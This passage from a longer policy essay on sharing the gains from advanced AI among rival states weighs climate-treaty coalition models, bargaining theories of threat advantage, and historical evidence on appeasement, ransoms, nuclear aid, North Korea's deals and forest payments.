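Economists have used computer models of climate treaties to compare fair sharing rules with stable ones. As with AI, no court can make a country join, and every country gains when others hold back. A country that leaves still benefits from the remaining members' emission cuts, so leaving is often attractive.

In *The impact of surplus sharing on the stability of international climate agreements*, Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera (2006) divided the world into 12 regions and looked for stable coalitions, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Each member got what it would have had without a treaty, plus a share of the coalition's gains. Under every sharing rule they tested, only small coalitions were stable. The most successful one came from sharing in proportion to current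 emissions, which favours the biggest polluters.

*Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) gives the detailed results. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain from full worldwide cooperation each coalition achieved.

| Larger shares go to regions with | Stable coalition | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher current emissions | United States, China, Eastern Europe, energy exporters | 36% |
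| Higher GDP | European Union, China | 24% |
| No difference, all shares equal | China, India, Eastern Europe | 13% |
| Lower income per person | China, India | 9% |
| Larger population | China, energy exporters | 6% |
| Lower current emissions | Brazil with either China or Eastern Europe | 1% |

Without payments between members, no coalition was stable, so even the weakest of these rules helped. But under the last four, which Finus links to ideas of fairness, neither the United States nor the European Union nor Japan stayed in, because those rules would have required rich regions to pay more than the treaty was worth to them. Sharing by GDP worked better because the European Union paid China enough to keep it in the coalition, but not so much that the European Union wanted to leave.

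Finus also finds that coalitions with closed membership are more stable than open ones. In the same model, again without payments, three coalitions became stable once newcomers needed the consent of every existing member. Without that rule, some outsiders would have joined for their own benefit and made existing members worse off, and those members would have left. This is a problem for a fairness scheme, which has to be open to everyone with a claim.

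*The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) compared five climate models and tested fairness rules against payments designed to give each member at least what it could get by leaving. In a later version of the 12-region model, 23 coalitions could keep all their members without payments. With payments designed for stability, 2,130 could, about half of all possible coalitions. Only nine could when everyone in the coalition got an equal emissions allowance, and none could under a rule based on historical responsibility. With the stability payments, the best coalition achieved 38% to 100% of the possible gain in four of the models and 11% in the fifth.

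The fairness rules often moved money in the wrong direction, from regions tempted to leave to regions that would have stayed anyway. In the 12-region model, they also moved between $1.5 trillion and $4 trillion on average, when about $0.5 trillion was enough to keep the coalitions together.

Disturbingly, stability payments can take money from those most at risk. In three of the five models, the regions that stood to lose most from climate change were clearly less likely to receive money and more likely to pay it. They gained so much from the treaty that they would have stayed in even if they had to pay. An AI fund designed only for stability might treat P the same way. Its people would suffer badly in a catastrophe but cannot threaten to cause one, so the cheapest stable scheme could charge them for their safety instead of merely giving them nothing.

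Payments can't always hold an agreement together. Nagashima, Dellink and colleagues (2009), in *Stability of international climate coalitions*, divided the gains in proportion to what each region could get by staying outside. Some stable coalitions then included both the United States and China, but no rule they tried could hold all 12 regions together. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that the best payment rule for a one-off treaty is no longer the best once countries can renegotiate. An AI agreement would probably need frequent renegotiation, since a rival's programme can change a great deal in a year.

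None of this counts against the combined scheme, because the fairness rules that failed did not first give each member what it could get by leaving. In *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, Eyckmans and Finus (2004) study rules that do guarantee this amount and differ only in how they divide the remainder. All of these rules lead to the same set of stable coalitions, so the remainder can go to the poorest member without driving anyone else out.

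Giving it to the poorest may even help. *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse* (2025) describes a simulation, again with 12 regions, in which people dislike inequality, especially when they are behind. Each member first gets what it could have by leaving, if the coalition can afford it. The rest goes wherever it most increases the members' total satisfaction, often to the poorest. In a coalition of the European Union, China, India and Africa, for example, Africa gets the whole remainder, the European Union pays the most, and China comes out almost even.

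With typical levels of dislike for inequality, the largest stable coalitions under this rule had four members. One of them, made up of the United States, China, India and Africa, achieved about 18% of the best possible emission cuts, while no other sharing rule achieved more than 5%. All the rules compared first gave members what they could get by leaving, so this rule's advantage came entirely from members' dislike of inequality. Richer members were slightly happier to stay in a coalition that helped the poorest, and none of them envied another rich member's share of the remainder.

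When the simulation assumed a much stronger dislike of being behind, some stable coalitions had nine members. An even stronger dislike reduced the maximum to two. The typical levels come from laboratory experiments with individuals, and a government negotiating with a military rival may dislike being behind much more or much less.

Models of climate treaties are also an imperfect guide to AI. If one region leaves a climate treaty, the world gets a little warmer, but the other members' cuts still help. An AI developer that ignores an agreement and causes a catastrophe may destroy everything the others were going to share, so a coalition covering a third of the dangerous actors is worth much less. However, few actors can build frontier AI, and a coalition of four could include most of them.

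## Whether shares that follow the power to threaten can be just

It is a question for moral philosophy whether a rival that could wreck the leader's data centres has a right to be paid for not doing so. The modern debate about it began with *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), which imagines Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who live in adjoining flats and must divide the evenings' playing time between them.

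Matthew and Luke would each most like to play alone. Matthew would rather both of them played at once than neither, and Luke has the opposite preference. If they fail to agree, Matthew can play every evening, which would bother Luke more than it would bother Matthew. Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

Braithwaite built on the game theorist Howard Raiffa's method, as Suppes (1958) explains in a review of the lecture. An arbitrator measures how far each possible outcome favours one musician over the other. In an imaginary contest, each musician then uses threats, which nobody carries out, to try to shift that gap in his own favour. The arbitrator keeps the resulting gap fixed and looks for the arrangement that makes both musicians as well off as possible.

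The method needs a common unit for comparing Luke's enjoyment with Matthew's. Braithwaite obtained one by assuming that each would gain equally from a certain change of strategy while the other played safe. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the musicians would accept the unit, because Braithwaite defended it mainly with the geometry of a parabola.

### Rawls's objection

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example. In his version, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Braithwaite's analysis would then let Matthew play whenever and as often as he liked. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, because being a drummer doesn't give someone a better claim to play in the evenings.

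Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". His main reason is that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning. Such principles have to rank claims by facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate others. Trial by combat also settles disputes, but it fails this requirement because it ranks claims by who can fight.

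Rawls accepts game theory as mathematics and as an account of how amoral egoists would behave, but he objects to its starting point. If bargaining begins from whatever preferences and positions people happen to have, any unfairness in them will carry over into the agreement. On Rawls's 1958 account, a practice is fair only if no participant has to give in to claims they regard as illegitimate; otherwise, the relationship rests partly on force.

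A threat can distort an agreement without any violence. John Locke imagined free and equal people agreeing to form a government while knowing their own sex, wealth and talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that women and propertyless men might then rationally give up their political rights to gain the other benefits of living under a government. Propertied men could hold out for these terms, and only they would rule. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to prevent this. According to Otsuka, he later wanted to measure everyone's gains from an equal division, because gains measured from an unequal society carry over the bargaining advantages that past injustice created.

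Rawls presents his remark about threat advantage as an assumption, and it is harder to defend than it looks. Many respectable institutions let bargaining power affect what people get. Wages, for example, depend partly on whether the union or the employer could better survive a strike, and few people think this makes every wage agreement unjust. Anyone who thinks morality works to everyone's advantage faces a deeper problem, because a rule that ignores bargaining power may leave the strong worse off than they would be without it. Rawls can reply that the strong gain compared with an equal division, but they may ask why the rule should be compared with that instead of with what they could get by refusing.

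### How much a threat is worth

The mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide a gain. Suppose A and B have 100 to share and both care equally about each unit. If they disagree, A gets a and B gets b. Nash's solution is the division, x for A and y for B, that makes

(x − a) × (y − b)

as large as possible. With money that the two can divide freely, each party gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. A's share is therefore (100 + a − b)/2.

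In *The Bargaining Problem*, Housman (2025) gives pairs of students four minutes to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, one student gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Leaving the chocolate aside, Nash's solution would give $7 to the student with the $4 fallback and $3 to the other. Housman forbids the students to make threats from outside the game.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats are allowed. The table shows how threats affect the division of 100.

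| If A and B fail to agree | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A gets 20, B gets 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A gets 10, B loses 40 | 75 | 25 |
| Both lose 40 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, A has something to fall back on, perhaps a smaller project of its own. In the third, A has found a way to hurt B and will use it if the talks fail. The total is still 100, so A contributes no more than before, but its share rises by 15. Carrying out the threat would leave A worse off by 10 and B by 40, and A gains half of the difference. A gains from any threat that would hurt B more than it would hurt A. In the last row, B has acquired the means to retaliate and gets its half back, though its moral claim hasn't changed.

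The threat works only if B believes it. If the talks failed, A would do better to walk away with 20 than to attack and get 10, so the theory has to assume that A can commit in advance to attacking. A's threat payoff is still 20, and A would prefer any agreement worth more than 20 to it over no agreement. The other 55 that A receives comes from bargaining.

Choosing a different standard theory of bargaining with threats would not help B. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* shows that all the major solutions, including those of Nash and Raiffa, give the same answer for two parties who can transfer money freely. Kalai and Kalai split the problem into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the third row, the cooperative part gives each side 50. The competitive part then moves 25 from B to A, half of A's advantage of 50 in a fight.

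### Why power might have to count

The most persuasive case for letting power affect people's shares is that rules which ignore it will not last. Rawls traces the idea to the Greek Sophists and to Glaucon's speech in Plato's *Republic*. On this view, which philosophers now call justice as mutual advantage, justice is a truce between people who would dominate one another if they could but are too evenly matched to try.

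Thomas Hobbes gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that agreements without force behind them are only words, so people need a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the rules. He thought people should accept one another as equals, not that the strong should get more. Even if nature had made people unequal, he argued, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Where power really is fairly even, mutual advantage can support equal shares.

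The economist Ken Binmore points out that a society has no outside enforcer, since even its police and judges have to find it worthwhile to do their jobs. The only rules that can last are therefore self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by breaking them as long as the others keep them. Usually many sets of rules would pass this test, and Binmore thinks that a sense of fairness evolved to help people settle on one of them without a fight. Rules that fail the test won't last, even if people consider them fair.

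This argument is serious, especially when applied to states, but it does not justify giving A 75. It shows only that A will not stay in an agreement that gives it less than 20. Any division that gives A more than 20, including 50–50, leaves A better off than walking away, so people can still choose among a wide range of divisions on grounds of fairness. Binmore is less hopeful about what they will choose. He expects their standards for comparing one another's gains to adapt over time until the outcome they consider fair is the one that bargaining would have produced anyway.

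Mutual advantage can give even a party that cares only about itself a reason to accept less, by showing that it would do better from a deal than from a fight. Telling such a party that its share is unfair gives it no such reason. The drawback is that mutual advantage offers only reasons of self-interest. If A attacks B and ends up worse off, A's only mistake on this view is to have misjudged its own interests.

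### Gauthier's limit on threats

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to keep the appeal to self-interest while excluding gains from harming others. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), rational people bargain with full knowledge of their talents and possessions, but they may not bargain with anything they got by making others worse off. Gauthier calls this rule the Lockean proviso. A has made B worse off if B would have fared better in A's absence. The rule makes an exception for people who could avoid harming others only by making themselves worse off.

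Without A, B would have had 0, so the proviso excludes the threat to reduce B to −40. It doesn't exclude A's 20, as long as A could earn it without harming B. The bargaining therefore starts from 20 for A and 0 for B, and the split goes back to 60–40. Under Gauthier's own bargaining rule, both sides give up the same proportion of the most they could hope to gain, but here it gives the same answer as Nash's.

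The proviso would also reduce what a leader in AI owed a rival. In the earlier example with two claimants, a race leaves the leader with 55 and the rival with 20, and destroys 25. Nash's solution would give the rival 32.5. Suppose the rival's sabotage caused 15 of the 25 lost. Without the sabotage, the leader would have had 70 after a race, and Nash's solution would give the rival only 25. Sabotage is easy to exclude in principle, but it is much harder to say how far a state makes others worse off by building risky AI of its own, especially when the leader is taking similar risks.

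Gauthier still has to explain why a party with real power would obey the proviso. He imagines slave owners who free their slaves in return for a promise to continue serving voluntarily, which saves the owners the cost of guards and chains. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. Coercion is therefore a poor basis for willing cooperation, and people who want it should start from terms that nobody imposed.

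Gauthier's argument works well when making the deal removes the power to coerce. If the owners could put the chains back on, the former slaves would have good reason to go on serving. A state that can resume its sabotage at any time is in the same position as those owners, and the argument gives it little reason to accept a smaller share. If the state has no wish to cooperate with the people it harms, their position is even worse, because the proviso applies only between people who expect to gain by cooperating.

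### People with nothing to bargain with

That limit is the main moral objection to justice as mutual advantage. In an essay excerpted in *Contemporary Political Theory*, Allen Buchanan (1990) groups Gauthier with David Hume and the Greek philosopher Epicurus as thinkers who tie justice to what people can do for or to each other. Hume suggested that creatures like us who could not harm us could hope for mercy but not justice. Gauthier ties justice to the ability to contribute. Buchanan calls the abilities to harm and to contribute strategic capacities because a person can use either to influence people who care only about themselves.

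Someone born too severely disabled ever to contribute would then have no right to any support, even in a rich society. Gauthier accepts something close to this. He writes that modern medicine increasingly transfers benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being, and that such people fall outside the moral relationships his theory supports. If the theory covers all moral rights, as Gauthier intends, even using these people in painful experiments would not wrong them. Buchanan takes this as strong evidence against the theory, and most people would agree.

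Buchanan's other argument, which matters more for technology, is that whether people can contribute depends on how their society organises work as well as on their own abilities. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be shut out of an economy that runs on written contracts, yet manage well among hunter-gatherers. More capable people often gain from the more complex arrangement, so the choice between the two sets their interests against other people's. That choice can be just or unjust, but we cannot judge it by a theory that gives claims only to contributors, because the choice determines who the contributors are. If AI made most human work worthless, millions of people would lose their claims under such a theory because of somebody else's decision.

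Contributions may still count. Buchanan allows that in some voluntary projects, only those who help to make the product may have a claim to share it. People who take no part can still have a general right to a minimum on other grounds, such as need. In a text published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), Martha Nussbaum argues that a contract for mutual advantage between similarly placed parties cannot provide an adequate account of global justice. She starts instead from what every human being needs to live a full life.

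### Justice as impartiality

The political philosopher Brian Barry called the main alternative "justice as impartiality". On this view, just terms are ones that nobody could reasonably reject, and people have reason to abide by them because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others. This covers people without leverage, since they too can have good reasons to reject an arrangement.

A's 75 has three parts: 50 from an equal split, 10 because A has something to fall back on, and 15 because A can hurt B. B can reasonably reject the 15, since A's only ground for it is that it could hurt B. A's claim to the 10 is less clear. It is fair if the fallback comes from years of A's own work, but weak if it comes from a lucky location or from land that A's grandparents stole. The equal split is only a starting point, because B might need the money much more than A does.

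Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, defend an argument, which Barry found in Rawls, that is meant to reach fair shares through bargaining without threats. Talents are a matter of luck, so the parties start from equality. They move to an unequal division if it makes everyone better off, and choose the most equal of the efficient divisions. In the example they would stay at 50–50, since any other division of a fixed 100 makes one of them worse off. Where higher pay for some people increases what there is to share, the argument leads to Rawls's difference principle.

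The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the argument is inconsistent, because if talented people don't deserve more at the start, they don't deserve more later just because everyone gains. Fisher and McClennen answer that it would be irrational to keep equal shares when another arrangement makes everybody better off. But often equal shares leave everybody worse off only because talented people will not work as hard for equal pay. Cohen compared them with a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, and that the parents should therefore pay the ransom. The comparison is harsh, since a surgeon who declines extra shifts doesn't harm anyone in the way a kidnapper does. Still, it shows how hard it is to keep leverage out of a theory of justice, even Rawls's.

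### Paying without owing

Paying a share that follows the power to threaten can be right even if the share is unjust, just as it can be right for a family to pay a ransom. On this middle view, B's reason to pay doesn't give A a claim to the money.

The law of treaties draws roughly the same line between harming and withholding. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side procured it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The conference that wrote the convention also condemned economic and political pressure but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty, so a state that obtains good terms by refusing to sell something usually keeps them.

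People can deserve what they win through threats, and the middle view would be too simple if it denied this. Indonesia had a good case for a share of the vaccines before it withheld its flu samples, and withholding them got others to listen. A useful test is whether the claimant would still have a good case without the leverage. Indonesia would, and so would workers striking for wages their employer had agreed to pay, but a state whose whole case was that it could sabotage a data centre would not.

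A sharing scheme would treat three kinds of payment differently.

| | Payment to prevent harm | Payment for a contribution | Share owed in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The least that will prevent the harm | What the parties agree without coercion | What need or another moral claim supports |
| When it ends | When the threat ends | When the contribution ends | When the claim ends |
| If the payer no longer needs the recipient's cooperation | The payer may stop | The payer may stop once it has met its contracts | The payer must continue |

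One recipient may get more than one kind of share. A rival state might receive a payment for holding back from sabotage, a fee for chips it supplies, and aid for its poorest citizens. If it gave up its ability to sabotage, only the first payment would end. The leader could also strengthen its defences against sabotage without owing the rival anything for the lost leverage.

Promises complicate the rule that payment ends with the threat. A rival has little reason to dismantle a dangerous programme if the money will stop once it does, so the leader may have to promise payments that continue afterwards. Once the rival has dismantled the programme, it has a claim to those payments, based on the promise and on what it gave up in reliance on it. If the rival obtained the promise by threatening an attack, many people would deny that it binds the leader morally, just as a promise made at gunpoint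 does not. The leader might still have good reason to keep it, because breaking it could make other states less willing to trust its later promises.

The middle view also leaves open whose money the leader may use. People may hand their own wallets to a robber, but not a neighbour's. In the earlier fund of 100, the poor region would have received 51.25 under leximin, but received 30 once the other groups had taken their threat payoffs. Those payments may have been in the region's interest if they prevented a disaster. But if the others had no right to what they took, the region has borne 21.25 of the cost of buying them off, and it has a case for recovering that money once the danger has passed, first from those who made the threats.

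## Whether paying those who threaten brings peace or more threats

A leader that pays a rival it owes nothing may not get peace in return. Winston Churchill mocked the appeaser as someone who feeds a crocodile in the hope that it will eat him last. If he was right, a fund that paid everyone able to sabotage AI development would strengthen the leader's rivals and attract new ones.

### The case for refusing

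The oldest argument for refusing is that giving in creates a reputation that invites more threats. In Thucydides' history, Pericles warns the Athenians that if they give in to Sparta, they will immediately face a greater demand. Economists modeled this argument mathematically in 1982, as Treisman (2004) explains in *Rational Appeasement*, using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. When a competitor opens in one town, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war, which costs more than it saves in that town. But competitors suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars. Even a chain that hates them then gains by fighting early on, because if it gave in once, every other competitor would learn that it is safe to enter.

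Payment can also create new threats. The earlier example with four groups left 30 for the poor region. Suppose a state with no interest in frontier AI could spend 4 on a programme that would let it secure 10 by refusing to cooperate. If the fund pays threat payoffs, the state gains 6 by building the programme. Three such newcomers would take the whole 30, after spending 12 on programmes they wanted only for the payment. A reputation for toughness would not solve this, because once a newcomer can do real damage, paying it may be sensible, and the newcomer can foresee that.

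A rival state may also use the payment to become more dangerous. Cash frees up its own money for chips, and shared technology directly helps its AI programme. The leader might then face a larger demand from a stronger rival.

### When conceding deters better than fighting

Treisman replies that fighting uses up resources that a state with several potential enemies may need later. In his model, a central power demands a payment from two challengers in turn. Each can pay or refuse, and if one refuses, the centre can fight or accept the refusal. A strong centre recovers the full amount from a first fight but less from a second, because fighting wears it down. A weak centre recovers nothing. The challengers do not know which kind of centre they face.

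Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre demands 15 from each challenger, a fight costs each side 10, and a strong centre recovers only half as much in its second fight. If the first challenger refuses and a strong centre fights it, the centre gains 5. A second fight would cost 10 and recover only 7.5, so the second challenger can refuse without being fought, and the centre ends with 5. If the centre instead lets the first challenger refuse, it would still gain 5 by fighting the second. The second challenger pays to avoid that fight, and the centre ends with 15. Conceding to the first challenger does not make the centre look weak, because a strong centre would concede too.

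Conceding works only if the second challenger already thinks the centre is probably strong, which in the example means a probability of at least 60%. The amount at stake also matters, because when it is between 10 and 20, a centre that fights the first challenger cannot deter the second. If fighting hardly weakened the centre, that range would shrink to almost nothing, and fighting to protect its reputation could make sense again. Conceding is also useless if a challenger's first demand would destroy the centre, or if the next challenger minds fighting so little that nothing deters it.

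Treisman's historical examples are Britain and Spain. Between 1895 and 1902, Britain gave way to the United States over a Venezuelan border, a Central American canal and the boundary of Alaska. It had other rivals, and at its height the Boer War tied up 300,000 British troops in South Africa. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the British navy mobilised and France backed down, so giving way to the United States had not convinced France that Britain was weak. Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought almost everyone to protect its prestige. A war in Italy drained money from its army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests, and other cases could support a different conclusion.

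Conceding can also buy time. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* defines appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions to avoid war, at least in the short term, and rejects the traditional view that Britain's concessions to Hitler were simply naive. A leader in AI could pay a rival while improving security at its own data centres.

Treisman's model is a much better answer to the argument about reputation than to the one about new threats, because it contains exactly two challengers and neither can make itself more threatening. Treisman also shows that the centre can demand less from a challenger that has less to lose from a fight. If challengers could choose how much they had to lose, they would therefore have an incentive to prepare to fight.

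### When sharing technology makes a race safer

Strengthening a recipient can be dangerous, depending on how far behind it is and how badly it wants to win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At the third level, deployment is safe.

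Stafford and colleagues model a race in which a state's loss is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster, and something in between, which they call enmity, if its rival wins. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3. The most powerful version of the technology a state can deploy carries a risk of disaster above 20%, and a version one step weaker carries 5%. Both states wait while the laggard is one level behind. If it catches up, both deploy the weaker version, because each fears that the other will win first. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% if the laggard starts one level behind, and about 9% if the two start level. Technology that helped this laggard catch up would therefore more than double the risk of disaster.

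The effect reverses if the laggard is desperate. In another of the paper's examples, the most powerful version carries an 11% risk of disaster and the weaker one 1%, and losing is almost as bad as a disaster. A laggard one level behind may then accept the 11% risk for a 3% chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy something just as powerful at a risk of only 1%, and it does. With enmity at 0.95, the chance of disaster is about 41% while the laggard is behind and 7% once it is level. A laggard too far behind to win even by gambling gives up, so shared technology could draw it back into the race unless it stops its own research, as in the pacts described earlier.

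Even sharing safety research can backfire. In the example with enmity of 0.3, suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. Both states would then deploy that version immediately, and the chance of disaster would rise from about 4% to 17%. A larger improvement would help, and so would the same improvement if the states were already reckless enough to deploy their most powerful versions.

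Reducing enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger in this model. That is a reason to share the winner's income, which makes losing less bad, rather than the technology. But the number of competitors is fixed in this model too, so it cannot show whether the promise of income would lead anyone to enter the race. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors would increase the risk.

### Ransoms and later kidnappings

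Kidnapping provides some of the best data on whether payment leads to more threats. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) studied political kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 in three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they make no concessions; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. For each group, it estimated how kidnappings responded to terrorists' earlier success in winning concessions, allowing for sudden changes in the underlying rate. These successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that governments that give in are "essentially trading one for one", because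 kidnappers take roughly one new hostage for each one they release.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, however, compares nationalities and finds no clear evidence that kidnappers target Americans less often because their government refuses to pay. Refusal does seem to leave hostages worse off. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*. Hatred of the United States may explain part of the gap.

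Both findings could be true. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes research suggesting that kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can and learn the person's nationality later. If so, a French ransom would also encourage kidnappings of Americans, and comparing nationalities would miss the effect. A country would also gain little by refusing to pay while others pay. Even the countries with a policy of refusal were not consistent. Kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of American cases between 2001 and 2013, compared with 24% for the ten countries that reportedly pay.

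A government's firm refusal to bargain can also lead kidnappers to target someone else. When Argentina's government refused in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government did bargain, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador a few months later. Uruguay mostly refused and had kidnappings anyway. In all three countries, kidnappings fell after the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on ransoms.

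The evidence that ransoms strengthen their recipients is thin. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, Lohse and Nyga (2025) compared two jihadist groups in West Africa and found that attacks by one, JNIM, became more frequent or more intense in the short term after two ransom payments. Two payments are too few to support a firm conclusion. JNIM received about $40 million for three European hostages in 2020, and Insight Monitor very roughly estimates its total revenue at $100 million a year, so a ransom of that size could matter a great deal. By contrast, ransoms made up at most an estimated 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

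Kidnapping resembles some AI threats much more than others. An employee who steals a model's weights and demands money is acting much like a kidnapper, except that nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A frontier AI programme, by contrast, takes years, enormous amounts of electricity and billions of dollars, so few actors could build one just to sell it.

### Civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes

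Civil nuclear aid is a better test of whether shared technology strengthens the recipient. From the 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and others supplied reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. In a 2009 article, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. India, the best-known example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

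Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that most scholars still want some arrangement against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though critics think that sharing peaceful technology has done more harm than good. Fuhrmann's result also has critics. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a special reason to ask for a reactor, so the wish for a bomb may lead to the aid rather than result from it. Most recipients never tried to build a bomb. Matthew Kroenig puts more weight on sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

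Nobody can observe which countries would have built nuclear weapons without the aid. Much of it was also meant to win allies and customers, so it is weak evidence on whether paying for restraint encourages threats. The closest parallel in AI is a transfer of chips or model weights, which can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Weights are harder to control than nuclear fuel, because inspectors can measure plutonium but cannot count secret copies of a file.

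### North Korea's two deals

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a direct payment to North Korea for giving up a dangerous programme. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, to be financed mostly by South Korea and Japan.

International inspectors watched the frozen sites for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. By then the power reactors were years behind schedule. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2007 it agreed to disable Yongbyon in exchange for up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid. It received most of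 the aid, then tested another bomb in 2009.

Paying North Korea probably delayed and shrank its nuclear programme without ending it. Critics of payment can point out that North Korea was paid twice to shut down the same reactor and still kept the bomb. But it never finished its two larger reactors, which American officials had expected to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Without the deal, North Korea might have had a large arsenal by 2002, or there might have been a war, which the United States had seriously considered in 1994.

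This is the closest of these cases to a deal between an AI leader and a rival. Satellites and inspectors can find a large data centre, much as they could watch Yongbyon, but research on better training methods, like enrichment, is easier to hide. The deal did not set off a rush of imitators, and no state is known to have started a nuclear programme mainly to trade it away. But few governments would want to try, because weapons programmes are expensive and draw heavy sanctions. Treisman adds that conceding to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not show that the United States lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons. The concession might still show those states that nuclear weapons are worth acquiring.

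### Paying countries that used to clear more forest

Rich countries pay some tropical countries for cutting down less forest than a baseline, which usually depends on how much they cleared in the past. Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion in 2008. Brazil's first baseline was the average area cleared in the Amazon from 1996 to 2005, about 19,500 square kilometres a year. Clearing had already fallen from almost 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 12,000 in 2007, largely because of satellite monitoring and tougher law enforcement. Brazil could therefore earn money without doing anything new, and its baseline would have been lower if it had protected the forest better in the 1990s.

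In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million for limiting deforestation. Guyana had cleared very little forest, so it would have earned almost nothing under a baseline that used only its own history. The agreed baseline averaged Guyana's low deforestation rate with the much higher rate of developing countries as a whole. Anand Roopsind and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Guyana lost 35% less tree cover between 2010 and 2015 than it would have without the programme. Losses increased again after the payments ended.

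Most of the clearing that set Brazil's baseline came before anyone had offered to pay, so Brazil did not clear forest to be paid for stopping. Some Russian chemical plants, however, did something close to that. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that the plants began producing far more of the gas once they could earn credits for the extra amount.

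An AI fund could have the same flaw. If it paid states for using less computing power than in the previous year, a state that expected to join would have reason to buy more chips first. A state that had never started a frontier programme would get nothing for its restraint.

### What separates success from failure

The cases differ in how much it costs to build a threat, whether the payer knows who can build one, and whether the payer can see what it gets in return.

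| Case | Cost of creating the threat | Possible claimants | What the payer can check | Timing of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | Low | Many, often unknown | The hostage's release, but not later restraint | Usually all at once |
| Civil nuclear aid | High | Known governments | Declared sites | Reactors are hard to take back |
| North Korea, 1994 | High | One government | Plutonium, but not secret enrichment | Oil every year, reactors much later |
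| Forest payments | Low | Known governments | Clearing, by satellite | After results |
| Rival frontier AI programme | Very high | Few, mostly known | Large data centres, but not all research | Can follow inspections |
| Stolen model weights | Low for an insider | Many, often unknown | Little | Usually all at once |

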